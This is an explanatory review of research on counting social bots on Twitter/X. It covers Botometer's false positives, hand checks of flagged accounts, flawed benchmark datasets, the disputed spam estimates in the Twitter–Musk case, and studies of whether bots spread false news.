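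The circularity argument is sound against counting accounts above an unchecked threshold, the method behind the best-known Botometer estimates. Gallwitz and Kreil went too far when they wrote that there was "little hope" of detectors having any value for estimating prevalence. Researchers can use a detector to choose which accounts to label, and so need fewer labels for the same precision. The labels must be correct, though, and the volunteers who labelled accounts in 2017 agreed with one another only moderately. Labelling enough accounts is feasible even without a detector. If one account in ten is a bot, a simple random sample of 1,000 correctly labelled accounts gives the share to within about two percentage points.

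## What checks of flagged accounts found

Between 2018 and 2022, several teams checked how often bot detectors misclassified people as bots. Some ran a detector on accounts whose owners they already knew, and others read the profiles that a study had counted as bots. Nearly all tested Botometer, and most of the accounts it had flagged turned out to belong to people. Bot researchers replied that some of these teams had used the wrong definition of a bot and had drawn conclusions much broader than their evidence supported.

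### Accounts whose owners were known

The accounts of members of the US Congress are a useful test because there is no doubt that the members or their staff run them. In April 2018, Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer gave 47 percent of the members on Twitter a bot score above 0.5. In May 2019 the figure was 0.4 percent. They suspected that the developers had meanwhile added these accounts to the training data as examples of people. The developers had also released a new version with a new scale between the two tests, which may explain part of the drop.

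Botometer did much worse on other groups that same month. It flagged 10.5 percent of NASA-related accounts, 12 percent of Nobel laureates, 17.7 percent of Reuters journalists and 35.9 percent of the staff of the German news agency dpa. It also missed 60.7 percent of the bots listed on Botwiki, a catalogue of creative bots, most of which are openly labelled as bots.

The communication researchers Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) ran the most systematic test of this kind, reported in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*. They assembled 4,134 accounts: 1,018 national politicians from Germany and the United States, 955 obvious bots (27 of them German-language), and 2,161 accounts from the collection that Varol's volunteers had labelled. A script fetched the scores every night from 3 March to 2 June 2019. They deliberately chose clear-cut cases, reasoning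 that a detector that failed on these would do worse on ordinary Twitter.

Botometer's performance depended heavily on the country. It distinguished US politicians from bots with an AUC of 0.93, about what its developers had reported, but its AUC was 0.77 for German politicians and the same bots. On the developers' own labelled accounts, its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.94 in their paper.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then resampled the accounts so that 15 percent were bots, the developers' upper estimate for Twitter. They applied two cutoffs from published studies, a bot score above 0.76 and a complete automation probability (CAP) above 0.25. CAP is the bot score adjusted for the rarity of bots.

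| Accounts | Rule | Flagged accounts that were bots | Bots that the rule caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Bot score above 0.76 | 59% | 20% |
| German politicians and bots | Bot score above 0.76 | 24% | 10% |
| All | CAP above 0.25 | 55% | 29% |
| German politicians and bots | CAP above 0.25 | 30% | 18% |

Missing real bots matters as much as flagging people by mistake. With all accounts and the 0.76 rule, Botometer would have flagged about 5 percent of a population in which 15 percent were bots. A count of flagged accounts can therefore consist largely of people and still understate the number of bots. But the bots missed here were mostly harmless and openly labelled, so the test doesn't show how many disguised propaganda accounts Botometer would miss. The 15 percent is also an assumption. If bots made up 5 percent of accounts, the same error rates would mean that about 30 percent of flagged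 accounts were bots, instead of 59 percent.

Accounts' scores also changed over time. Over the three months, 27.2 percent of the newly collected bots scored above 0.76 on some days and below it on others, as did 7.4 percent of the German politicians but only 0.6 percent of the American ones. The list of bots a team published could therefore depend on when it scored the accounts.

Botometer's developers suggested that some of the German politicians might have automated part of their posting. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then read the accounts of all 27 politicians with scores above 0.76. One had linked her Facebook page so that her posts there also appeared on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly been active.

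### Reading the accounts that studies had counted

Politicians and Nobel laureates are not typical users, and Gallwitz and Kreil accepted that hand-picked lists cannot show how a detector performs in a real study. They wanted to check the accounts that researchers had counted as bots, but found the researchers very reluctant to share their lists.

*Social bots in election campaigns* (Keller and Klinger, 2019) counted 9.9 percent of German parties' followers, about 83,000 accounts, as social bots. When Gallwitz and Kreil asked for examples, Keller sent four. All four belonged to German companies, had nothing to do with politics and did not appear automated.

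Without the full list, the pair used their own rerun of the study, which had classified 51.8 percent of the followers, or 270,572 accounts, as bots. They sorted these accounts by score and took every 2,500th, which gave them 109. For each one, they read the tweets and conversations, looked for odd timing patterns, and checked which programs had sent the recent posts. They concluded that none of the 109 was a bot.

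More than a fifth of the flagged accounts had tweeted exactly once. One belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017 and never received a reply. The pair found that they could reproduce the false flagging of such accounts, since any new account that posted a single tweet got a bot score close to the maximum. Other flagged accounts had not posted for months or years. A local branch of the Christian Democrats was cross-posting from Facebook and Instagram. Six people had let a game such as 8 Ball Pool tweet for them at least once, which players often do for an in-game reward.

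The pair concluded from this that the best guess for the number of social bots following German parties was zero. That is slightly too strong, because a sample of 109 without a single bot is compatible with a true share of up to about 3 percent, or some 7,000 of the flagged accounts. An account with one tweet also gives an inspector too little information to tell a bought follower from a person who lost interest. Still, it is hard to see how 9.9 percent could have been right unless the bots were among the low scorers or among accounts that nobody could judge from their profiles.

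Better evidence came from the one team that shared its list. In *Limited role of bots in spreading vaccine-critical information among active Twitter users*, Dunn, Surian and colleagues (2020) used Botometer on 5,124,906 accounts that tweeted about vaccines and counted 197,971 as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil sorted those 197,971 accounts by user number and took every 1,500th, 132 in all. Eleven no longer existed. They judged that 116 of the other 121 were run by people and showed no sign of automation.

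Many of the flagged accounts belonged to health professionals posting under their own names, among them a paediatric nurse practitioner in New York and a former director at the World Health Organization. Others belonged to organisations such as the Canadian Academy of the History of Pharmacy. A study of vaccine discussion included at least two of the accounts because they had retweeted an appeal for a canine blood donor that contained the word "vaccinations".

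The remaining five did use software. A hospital doctor had a service post for him, a Dutch website tweeted its job openings, one account retweeted everything tagged #GreenEnergy, and two others posted links about pit bulls and air travel. None of the five was trying to spread criticism of vaccines. If the sample was representative, about 190,000 of the nearly 198,000 "bots" were people.

This is the most convincing of the pair's checks. It covers the accounts that a published study counted, selected by a fixed rule. The pair also published every account name with a comment, so anyone could check the verdicts.

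### Two studies from the pandemic

Gallwitz and Kreil had been attacking bot research in public since at least 2017, so they may have been inclined to judge flagged accounts as human. Two other teams with no such history wanted to remove bots from their data before studying opinion, and followed Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's advice to check the detector by hand.

For *Why do people oppose mask wearing?* (2021), He, He and colleagues drew 500 random users from their collection of American tweets about masks. Two of them read the users' profiles, posting histories and conversations and found no social bots, which they defined as accounts that programs run to post automatically. Botometer flagged 29 of the 500, or 5.8 percent. Many of these were people who tweeted a great deal, and the team kept them because deleting them would have skewed its picture of public opinion.

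Poddar, Mondal and colleagues (2021), in *Winds of Change*, studied 675 users who had switched sides on vaccines between 2018 and 2021. The fourth version of Botometer gave 68 of them a score of 0.5 or more. The team read all 68 accounts and found that one was automated and shared articles from a personal blog.

Neither sample is much use for estimating how common bots were on Twitter. The mask study used only tweets with a location attached, which 1 to 2 percent of users allow, and a bot's owner has little reason to do so. The vaccine study looked at accounts whose stance had changed, and a propaganda bot's stance presumably doesn't change.

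The checks are more informative about the false positive rate. It was 5.8 percent in the first study and about 10 percent in the second, assuming that the accounts Botometer did not flag in that study were also people. With such rates, a flagged share of 15 percent can mean a true bot share of only 6 to 11 percent. Rates differ between Botometer versions and populations, so these numbers can't be used to correct the 2017 estimate, but errors of this size could affect it considerably.

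None of the teams examined the accounts behind the best-known claims about the 2016 election. Twitter had also removed a lot of spam by 2020, so a sample from the pandemic may contain fewer bots than one from 2016.

### What the detectors had learned

*Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for these errors. The MIT team tested the public collections of labelled accounts that researchers use to train and evaluate bot detectors. The best detectors score almost perfectly on some of these collections. The team tried to match those scores with small decision trees, which classify each account after at most four questions.

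In a widely used collection from 2017, a single yes/no question correctly sorted 98 percent of accounts as human or bot. One question that worked was whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake". The human accounts came from earlier research on natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to people who mentioned earthquakes to ask for more information. A program trained on this collection can learn to treat mentions of earthquakes as a sign that an account is human.

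Other collections had similar quirks. In one from 2020, checking only whether Twitter had verified an account gave 82 percent accuracy, within five points of the best published program, because the collection's makers had automatically labelled verified accounts as human. For the honeypot accounts of 2011, on which Indiana first trained Botometer, two questions were enough to reach 91 percent. An account's creation date mattered a lot, since the honeypots mostly caught spammers who had just signed up. That may partly explain why Botometer was so suspicious of new accounts, though Hays and colleagues did not test Botometer itself.

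Detectors trained on some collections mostly failed on the others, which suggests that these shortcuts don't reflect real differences between bots and people. The MIT team trained a larger model, a random forest, on all the collections but one and tested it on the one left out. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of people it classified correctly, was 55 percent on the 2020 collection and 52 to 57 percent on five others. Guessing would give 50 percent. The model reached 77 to 84 percent on three collections that shared accounts or methods with the training data. It used only three or four facts about each account, such as its number of followers, while Botometer uses over a thousand, so Botometer may well have transferred better.

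According to Hays and colleagues, *Bot, or not?* (Martini, Samula and colleagues, 2021) compared three public bot detection tools and found that their results differed significantly. Keller and Klinger, of the German party study, were among the paper's authors.

### The bot researchers' reply

Cresci and colleagues replied both to Gallwitz and Kreil and to Hays and colleagues at MIT. They had their own work to defend, because co-authors Yang and Menczer had helped build Botometer and Cresci's group had made several of the datasets that the MIT team criticized.

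Their main complaint about the hand checks is that the checkers used a narrower definition of a bot than Botometer's, which includes partial automation. They argue that Gallwitz and Kreil labelled automated news feeds and accounts that cross-post through apps as human. Gallwitz and Kreil also ignored suspended accounts in one analysis, counted them as people in another, and never published a set of labelling rules.

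The complaint about inconsistency is fair. The pair listed the Dutch job feed among the automated accounts, yet said the Reuters news account belonged to a person or organisation and that Botometer had misclassified it. But which definition the pair should have used is less clear than Cresci and colleagues suggest. In 2019 Botometer's developers considered only covert manipulators, a category that excludes a party branch sharing its Facebook posts on Twitter.

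The table gives a new count that resolves every dispute in Botometer's favour. It classes as bots all the cross-posters and game players the pair described, the eleven deleted accounts from the vaccine list, and the politician with the linked Facebook page.

| Flagged accounts | Number drawn | Bots, as the checkers counted | Bots, with every dispute resolved for Botometer | People, on the second count |
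|---|---|---|---|---|
| German party followers | 109 | 0 | 8 | 93% |
| Vaccine list of Dunn and colleagues | 132 | 5 | 16 | 88% |
| Mask study | 29 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Users who changed sides on vaccines | 68 | 1 | 1 | 99% |
| Politicians scoring above 0.76 | 27 | 0 | 1 | 96% |

The disagreement over partly automated accounts is about definitions and hardly changes the result. Even if all the party followers with a single tweet were counted as bots, roughly seven in ten accounts would still belong to people. Only Twitter could have established whether the eleven deleted accounts were bots. It may have removed them for automation, or their owners may have left. If all eleven were bots, the vaccine study's list of bots would still include about 174,000 people.

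Cresci and colleagues have a stronger argument about public figures. Social media teams often run these figures' accounts, so the accounts provide little evidence about ordinary users. This weakens the tests on Congress and on Nobel laureates, and to some extent Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's, but it doesn't affect the samples from published studies.

Gallwitz and Kreil called the field of social bot research "fundamentally flawed" after testing one detector. Neither they nor the MIT team tested any of the methods that look for groups of accounts acting together, so the critics' evidence does not support their verdict on the whole field. Their criticism of the published counts is better supported, because so many of those counts came from this one detector. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser described it as by far the most used in studies of Twitter bots, especially in social science.

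Cresci and colleagues consider it unfair of the MIT paper to compare a tiny decision tree that has memorised the quirks of one collection with a detector built for general use. They also argue that the quirks are not the collectors' fault. Bots in a network resemble each other, they say, because whoever runs it creates them together for one purpose, and nobody can draw a random sample of all bots when most of their owners are hiding. This is a good defence of the collectors, but it doesn't help anyone count bots, because a detector trained on known networks still has an unknown error rate on the rest of the platform.

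The two sides hardly differ on that point. Cresci and colleagues accept that detectors trained on labelled accounts work poorly on new ones, that many rely on obsolete data, and that their results vary over time and between tools. They write that no detector can find every type of bot, and they doubt that better technology will change this for long. They say researchers have published such warnings since 2013 and that Hays and colleagues gave them too little credit. The earliest of these warnings, however, was about sophisticated bots that escape detection, which would make the counts too low. Cresci and colleagues also want researchers to publish the accounts they classify as well as the scores. Gallwitz and Kreil similarly advised readers to ignore any bot count without a list of accounts.

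### Bots that platforms removed

Gallwitz and Kreil wrote that they had "yet to see a single credible example of a malicious social bot". Here the two sides disagree about a fact. Cresci and colleagues cite several kinds of evidence against the pair:

- Platforms adopted detectors that academics had developed and used them to remove large numbers of malicious accounts.
- Platforms removed accounts after studies had identified them as malicious bots.
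- Platforms independently removed accounts that researchers had also found suspicious, including in a 2020 study of cryptocurrency manipulation.

The independent removals are the best evidence because two parties with different data reached the same conclusion. A removal does not prove that an account was automated, since platforms also ban people who deceive others manually, but these accounts probably did not all belong to innocent users.

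The collections that Hays and colleagues examined include other possible malicious bots. One contains accounts that a single person allegedly automated to amplify right-wing messages in the United States, and another contains spam accounts that promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome in 2014. These labels also depend on the judgment of whoever collected the accounts, and some of the accounts may not have posed convincingly as people. Together with the removals, though, these accounts make it hard to argue that malicious bots were a myth.

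These examples are all particular networks that someone tracked down, so they do not support a bot percentage obtained by running millions of strangers' accounts through Botometer.

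## Later estimates of how many accounts are bots

Published estimates diverged further after 2018. Twitter put false and spam accounts at under 5 percent, Elon Musk said at least 20 percent, and a study of one topic reported almost half. Much of the difference arises because the estimates cover different populations. Nobody has been able to check the remaining disagreement against accounts known for certain to be bots or humans.

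### Twitter's figure of under 5 percent

Twitter regularly gave investors an estimate of the share of false or spam accounts among its "monetizable daily active users", the accounts that logged in and used Twitter on a given day through a website or app that could show them advertising. According to Varol, these averaged 237.8 million in mid-2022. Twitter stopped counting accounts once it had identified them as spam, so its 5 percent estimate refers to false accounts that it had missed.

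Parag Agrawal, then the chief executive, defended the method in 13 tweets on 16 May 2022 (Fortune, 2022). Each quarter, reviewers examined thousands of accounts drawn at random from the daily users. More than one reviewer judged each account, and they could see private information such as IP addresses and phone numbers. Agrawal did not believe outsiders could reproduce the estimate without that information.

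In principle, this design is better than those of the academic counts because it combines a random sample, a stated population and human judgment informed by private records. With 5,000 accounts and a true share of 5 percent, the margin of sampling error is only about 0.6 percentage points. But Twitter never published the reviewers' error rate, and it sold advertising based on its count of these users. According to Newsday, the company paid $809.5 million in 2021 to settle claims that it had overstated its growth and monthly user figures. Twitter also warned investors that the true number of false accounts could be higher than its estimate.

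The figure of under 5 percent also covered only fake or spam accounts among daily users, so it was not the estimate of automated accounts that many readers took it for. It excluded programs that post only through the API, which don't count as daily users because they never open the site or see an advertisement. It also excluded harmless bots, which don't count as spam, but included fake accounts that people run by hand.

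### The rival figures in Musk's lawsuit

Musk agreed in April 2022 to buy Twitter for $44 billion. On 13 May he announced that the deal was on hold because of questions about spam accounts, and in July he tried to withdraw. Twitter sued him in Delaware to make him complete the purchase.

In his countersuit, Musk claimed that a third of the "visible" accounts his team had assessed were fake. According to SLPI's *Doubts cast over Elon Musk’s Twitter bot claims*, a news report on a press institute's website, the team concluded from this that at least 10 percent of daily users were fake. Twitter objected, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Twitter v. Musk* (2022), that Musk's data included accounts that were not daily users and left out some that were, and that he had used a public web tool that rated his own account a likely bot. The objection about the data is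 more serious, since a single false positive is weak evidence of a detector's error rate.

Two groups of data scientists working for Musk had reached lower figures. They estimated in early July that 5.3 and 11 percent of accounts were fake, according to Reuters' *Twitter lawyer tells court Musk has not backed up claims* (2022). Twitter's lawyer cited the figures while arguing the company's case, but took them from documents obtained from Musk's side. Neither figure fits Musk's statement that the share was "wildly higher" than 5 percent, though 11 percent is more than twice Twitter's ceiling.

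The case might have produced the first outside audit of a platform's count. The judge, Kathaleen McCormick, ordered Twitter to give Musk's lawyers more of the data behind its estimate, according to Fox Business' *Judge orders more document production in Musk-Twitter suit*. She also refused to let Musk keep details of his own analyses secret. But Musk completed the purchase on 27 October 2022, and the case never went to trial.

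Musk then owned the records that would settle the question, but he does not seem to have published a count based on them. In 2026 he testified in a lawsuit by former shareholders, who accused him of using the bot issue to push down Twitter's share price. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Jury to Decide if Twitter Deal ‘On Hold’ Post Was Fraud* reports that he told the jury the 5 percent figure seemed to rest on little data and a flawed method. He still put the true share at 20 percent or more, according to Newsday.

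### How one platform yields 5, 20 or 33 percent

People who agree on which accounts are bots can still report very different percentages. Suppose that 100,000 accounts use a platform on a given day, and that 5,000 of them are bots. Of the 95,000 people, 2,000 post about an election twice each, and 500 of the bots post about it four times each. Bots are then 5% of the accounts in use that day and 20% of the accounts posting about the election, and they write a third of the posts about it.

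| What the percentage is a share of | Bots or their posts | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 5,000 | 100,000 | 5% |
| Accounts posting about the election | 500 | 2,500 | 20% |
| Posts about the election | 2,000 | 6,000 | 33% |

The share rises because these bots are almost five times as likely as people to post about the election, and post twice as often when they do. A newspaper could report any of the three figures as "the share of bots on the platform".

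Varol found a similar spread in real data using a single detector, BotometerLite, to score accounts from a public archive of tweets from the summer of 2021. Among accounts that still existed in 2022, 8.6 percent looked like bots. But 11.3 percent of the accounts had disappeared, and Twitter had probably suspended some of those for being bots. Counting every missing account as a bot raised the share to about 20 percent, which he considered too high. When he scored the profiles as they stood at the time of each tweet, the share was about 16.5 percent.

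Varol suggested that Twitter's figure might be lower because its daily users include people who log in only to read. If a third of daily users post on a given day, including every bot, then bots that make up 16.5 percent of posting accounts would make up 5.5 percent of daily users. The two estimates could therefore be compatible, but both could still be wrong.

### Ferrara's survey of earlier studies

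Ferrara (2022), in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, reviewed seven studies and concluded that between 9 and 21 percent of accounts engaged in some kind of spam. His average was about 12.5 percent of all Twitter accounts, "plus or minus 2%". He estimated that 18 to 30 percent of content was spam.

Only four of the seven studies estimate the share of accounts that are bots. Varol's team put it at 9 to 15 percent of active English-language accounts, which the survey's summary table gives as 9 to 14. The other three studies covered political discussions, which don't represent all of Twitter. Their estimates were 14.4 percent for the 2016 US election, about 18 percent for a campaign around leaked emails before the 2017 French election, and 21.1 percent for the 2018 US midterms. A simple average of the four is about 16 percent, and Ferrara does not explain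 how he arrived at 12.5.

He considered the estimates reliable partly because they were consistent and came with high accuracy figures. One of those figures, the 99.4 percent that the table lists under accuracy or confidence for the midterm study, is a mistake. By the survey's own account, it was the share of accounts without a Botometer score that Twitter had suspended. The consistency is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Ferrara co-wrote all seven studies except the one from Pew.

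He had also helped to build Botometer. In his author note he discloses that he served as trial expert on spam and false accounts in Twitter's case against Musk, but not which side engaged him. These interests are a reason not to treat the survey as an outside review of the field, though they don't make the figures wrong.

The survey does include evidence that bot counts might be too low. In 2018 a team led by Juan Echeverria tested the second version of Botometer on bots that other methods had found. Botometer gave high bot scores to more than 90 percent of the accounts in most collections of spam bots and fake followers, but to under 3 percent of the accounts in a network of half a million "bursty" bots.

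### Estimates for particular communities and topics

Most newer estimates cover only part of the platform. Tan and colleagues applied their BotPercent system to Twitter communities, including people who discussed political issues and people who interacted with Musk. In *What is a Social Media Bot?*, Ng and Carley (2025) used BotHunter, a detector developed by their group at Carnegie Mellon University, to compare bots with humans in about 5 billion tweets from some 200 million accounts. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) looked at accounts that endorsed false claims about cancer. GZERO Media's *Musk promised to rid X of bots, but they love his tweets* reports an analysis by Cyabra, the company behind the 11 percent estimate in Musk's lawsuit.

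| Who counted | Among whom | How | Share counted as bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 1,000 users per quarter discussing immigration, 2012–2022 | Several detectors combined | 6.9% on average |
| Tan and colleagues | Users who liked, shared or answered two polls that Musk held in 2022 | The same | 8–14% |
| Ng and Carley | Accounts posting about seven events, 2018–2021 | BotHunter score above 0.7 | About 20% on average, 43% for US elections |
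| *Deterrence Effects* | About 65,000 accounts that endorsed cancer misinformation | Botometer, averaged over 16 thresholds | 48.5% |
| GZERO Media | Accounts that interacted with five of Musk's posts about the 2024 election | Cyabra's analysis | About 20% |

Immigration had the highest average bot share of the 11 political topics that Tan and colleagues examined, so their figures for political discussion are less than half of what Bessi and Ferrara found among the busiest accounts in 2016. The figures may still be imprecise. BotPercent classified only 73 percent of individual accounts correctly in tests where half the accounts were bots. In such a group, bots mistaken for people and people mistaken for bots largely cancel out, but they may not where bots are rare. The estimated bot share for immigration is also below the range on which the team had tested the system.

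Musk's polls asked whether to reinstate Donald Trump on Twitter and whether Musk should step down as chief executive. Tan and colleagues wrote that bots could have changed the outcome, although nobody outside the company knew which accounts had voted. They are right that a bot share of 8 percent would have been enough in the first poll, which ended 51.8 to 48.2, if the bots had voted together. The second ended 57.5 to 42.5, so even if 14 percent of all votes had come from bots on the winning side, that side would still have won by a point without them.

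Ng and Carley's average of 20 percent seems to weight all seven events equally, from superhero films to the pandemic, even though the pandemic collection apparently supplied nearly all of their 200 million accounts and the US election collection only about a million. The average is not the share of bots among all the accounts. They treated it as consistent with Musk's 20 percent, but that comparison adds little because he had not published a method for his number.

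They also point out that BotHunter still classified 20 percent of users as bots in data from 2023 to 2025, and take this as a sign that it continues to work. But a detector that wrongly flags a steady share of people would also produce a steady result. The 0.7 threshold came from a search for a score that gave stable classifications over time, and stable classifications are not necessarily accurate.

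The cancer study's precise-looking figure may mean little. Earlier studies had used thresholds anywhere from 2.5 to 4 on Botometer's five-point scale, so the cancer study averaged the results for every step in that range. The average depends on the range chosen, just as a single result depends on the threshold chosen. A third of the original 96,836 accounts had no score, mostly because they had disappeared or Twitter had suspended them, and these missing accounts may have included many of the real bots.

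Another 2026 paper, *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?*, puts bots at 43 percent of accounts and 52 percent of posts. These numbers apparently come from a dataset assembled by Alarfaj and colleagues, who probably built it to train bot detectors. If so, they chose the proportion of bots themselves, and 43 percent is the share of bots in their dataset, not on X.

### Whether anyone has validated an estimate

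No estimate of the share of bots on Twitter or X appears to have passed an independent check against accounts whose operators are known to the checkers. *You are a Bot!* (2023), a study of how Twitter users accuse each other of being bots, describes such data as "rarely available". It considers whether the accusations could replace that data and concludes that researchers should not simply use them that way.

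In one partial check, a 2022 study described in Ferrara's survey, Chang and Ferrara had three people review 200 accounts from the discussion of COVID-19. On average, the reviewers agreed with Botometer on 88 percent of the accounts. This is much better than the results the critics obtained from flagged accounts, but it measures agreement between a detector and people who were also judging from public information.

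In *How would you measure the prevalence of Spam/Fake accounts on Twitter?*, Surge AI, which sells human labelling, used its moderators instead of a bot detector. They looked at 250 recent followers of Twitter's own account, and six (2.4 percent) seemed to be spam. A sample of that size is compatible with a true share of about 1 to 5 percent. Surge AI acknowledged that such samples are not random, and passive followers of one account may differ a lot from people who post.

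Twitter's staff had the best means of checking. In an article on the company's site, Yoel Roth, its head of integrity, recalled checking lists of suspected bots one account at a time to see how many were automated, fake or part of a Russian campaign. "The number was zero," the article quotes him as saying. His claim supports Gallwitz and Kreil, but nobody outside Twitter could verify it without the lists.

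### The end of free data in 2023

In 2023 outside researchers lost free access to even the public data when Musk's company, which he renamed X that year, ended free use of its API. Yang, Varol and colleagues wrote that many projects were cancelled or suspended as a result, including studies of spammers and social bots. Botometer has since been able to offer only scores based on data from before June 2023.

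Ng and Carley calculated that collecting their 5 billion tweets again would take 5,000 months and cost $25 million at 2025 prices, when $5,000 a month bought one million tweets. At that rate, Bessi and Ferrara's 20.7 million tweets would take 21 months to collect and cost more than $100,000. Some measurement has continued, mostly by companies such as Cyabra and by groups with existing data or money, but a doctoral student can no longer repeat someone else's count to check it.

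The new prices probably changed the number of bots as well, since many harmless ones had depended on free access. *The Botization of Science?* (2023), a study of bots that tweet about research papers, cautions that its results may no longer apply to X for this reason. Estimates from before 2023 are therefore a poor guide to the number of bots on X today, even if they were accurate at the time.

The EU's Digital Services Act was supposed to restore some access. It requires very large platforms to give qualified researchers data that is already public, if they need it to study serious risks in the EU. Since 29 October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data. In January 2024, Yang, Varol and colleagues called the practical value of these rights uncertain, and X's conduct has since given grounds for that doubt. In December 2025 the European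 Commission fined the company €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

By late 2026, no estimate of bots on X based on this access seems to have become widely known. The right to internal data could in principle let outsiders draw a random sample of accounts and use sign-in records to judge which are bots, the kind of study that has been missing. Such a study would cover only risks in the EU, and X would have to hand over the records.

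## Whether bots changed what people saw or believed

Even an exact count of the bots on Twitter would not show whether they influenced anyone. People who raised the alarm often failed to separate four claims: that bots existed, that they posted a lot, that people saw their posts, and that those posts changed people's opinions or votes. Bots certainly existed, and some accounts, automated or not, posted enormous amounts. Finding out what people saw is much harder, and finding out whether it changed their minds is harder still.

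Some researchers traced how posts spread between accounts, using detectors to decide which accounts were bots. Others surveyed Twitter users more than once to see whether contact with accounts that Twitter had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA) changed their opinions, but people, not bots, ran the best known of those accounts. Nobody seems to have followed a group of voters through an election and measured their contact with bots.

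### Bots and the spread of false news

The most cited evidence that bots spread false news comes from the Indiana University group behind Botometer. In *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) tracked 120 websites that fact-checkers and news organisations had listed as unreliable. They collected every public tweet that linked to the sites' articles between mid-May 2016 and March 2017, a total of 13.6 million. They scored a random sample of the accounts that had shared at least one article and counted those above 0.5 as bots. By this rule, only 6 percent of the accounts were bots, but they had posted 31 percent of the tweets.

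The sample seems to have contained 915 accounts, so the 6 percent classified as bots were about 55 accounts. Some accounts posted the same article hundreds of times, so reclassifying a few of them as human could change the 31 percent considerably. Shao and colleagues got similar results with other thresholds and reported that bot scores did not depend on how much an account posted. But trying other thresholds doesn't show whether the detector mistook very active people for bots, as Varol and colleagues had found it tended to do.

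The Indiana team also looked for signs that bots were gaining an audience. Likely bots were especially common among the accounts that shared a viral article in the first seconds after it appeared. The accounts with the highest bot scores tended to mention people with many followers, and one of them mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets linking to the same false claim about illegal votes. People retweeted likely bots about as often as they retweeted other people.

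If the labels are right, this shows that bots had some human audience, but not that the articles would have spread less without them. An account that shares an article within seconds may be the website's own automatic feed, and nothing in the data shows that Trump read the 19 tweets. The team also found that articles with more bot tweets had disproportionately more human tweets, but a sensational story attracts both. When the researchers deleted accounts from their map of retweets to see how much sharing disappeared, deleting the most retweeted accounts had the largest effect, and those accounts were unlikely to be bots.

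In *The spread of true and false news online* (March 2018), Vosoughi, Roy and Aral instead attributed the faster spread of false news on Twitter to people. They studied about 126,000 chains of retweets between 2006 and 2017, all spreading stories that fact-checkers had investigated. False stories were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted than true ones. False stories also spread farther and faster whether the team included or removed the accounts that BotOrNot, the earlier name of Botometer, identified as bots, and a second detector gave the same result. Bots had sped up true and false stories about equally.

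The two findings are compatible. Vosoughi and colleagues explained why false stories spread faster than true ones, and bots could have greatly boosted both kinds without changing the difference between them. Shao and colleagues added that Vosoughi's team had studied only fact-checked stories and had overlooked bots that reshare links first posted by people. The second objection has some merit, because Twitter credits every retweet to the original author. If a bot's retweet prompts 50 people to retweet the same post, deleting the bot from the data removes one retweet and leaves the 50.

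Vosoughi and colleagues also relied on a bot detector. If most of the accounts it flagged were human, deleting them would remove a fairly arbitrary group of users and probably change the results little. They also found, without using a detector, that accounts spreading false stories were less active than those spreading true ones, which doesn't fit the picture of hyperactive bots. Twitter, which had an interest in this answer, funded the research and supplied the data.

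### Two studies of the Catalan referendum

Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico (2018), in *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems*, studied Twitter during the Catalan independence referendum of 1 October 2017. They collected about 3.6 million tweets from 523,000 accounts. Their own program, which used ten facts about each account, classified nearly one in three accounts as bots, and these accounts wrote 23.6 percent of the posts. In the abstract, they describe bots "bombarding Independentists with violent contents".

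That description is misleading. About 74 percent of the contacts from bots to people were retweets, which send no new content to the person retweeted. A retweet repeats that person's own post to the retweeter's followers, and the team did not measure whether any of them saw it. The researchers also read 2,413 tweets and found that the bots mainly passed on headlines from popular news accounts. Given the violence on the day of the vote, one would expect alarming headlines from news feeds or from people following the news. Stella and colleagues had better evidence for their view in a group of hostile hashtags around one that means "they are beasts", which only supposed bots had posted. But that evidence also depends on whether the program classified those accounts correctly.

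In tests on labelled collections, the program wrongly classified 12 percent of people as bots. Correcting for false positives with the team's own error rates lowers a bot share of one third to about 24 percent. The error rate on the Catalan accounts may well have been higher than in the tests.

De Domenico later returned to the referendum with the communication researcher Sandra González-Bailón in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events* (2021), which also covered the French yellow vest protests of 2018. Their classifier labelled about four in ten accounts in each case as unverified bots. It also found botlike behaviour in accounts that Twitter had verified, 2,958 in the Catalan data and 4,117 in the French data. These belonged to news organisations, journalists and public figures, and the researchers put them in a separate category called "media".

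These verified accounts were by far the most retweeted. The unverified bots were only slightly more prominent than ordinary people. The researchers also used a panel that records which websites people visit, to test whether bots made some news outlets more prominent on Twitter than on the web. Outlets that did better on Twitter were retweeted by more bots but also by more people, and the share of bots made no difference. It is hard to believe that four in ten participants were bots, but if they were, they had surprisingly little effect on which news sources stood out.

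### What reached people's timelines

Dunn (2020) pointed out in *Do Twitter bots spread vaccine misinformation?* that a tweet from an account without followers reaches almost nobody. He thought researchers counted posts largely because it was easy. His team instead started with readers, looking up whom 53,188 active US users followed and matching these lists to about 21 million tweets about vaccines from January 2017 to December 2019.

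Over those three years the median user could have seen 757 tweets about vaccines in this way. Of those, 27 were critical of vaccines and none came from a bot. Only 2.1 percent of users ever retweeted a bot's post about vaccines. But a quarter of users could have seen 12 or more tweets from bots, and the figures would miss any bots that Botometer failed to detect. Vaccines before the pandemic also drew less attention than a presidential election.

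Dunn's team used Botometer to identify bots, and Gallwitz and Kreil judged that most of the accounts it had counted as bots belonged to people. They concluded that studies of bots' influence based on Botometer had "just investigated false positives and artifacts". But false positives made bots look more common in timelines than they were, so Dunn's low figure would probably be even lower without them.

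| Study | How the team identified bots | What people wrongly counted as bots do to the result |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Botometer, threshold 0.5 | Overstate the bots' 31% share of tweets |
| Stella and colleagues | Own classifier | Overstate the number of bots and credit them with people's anger |
| Vosoughi and colleagues | BotOrNot and a second detector | Make it less informative to compare results with and without bots |
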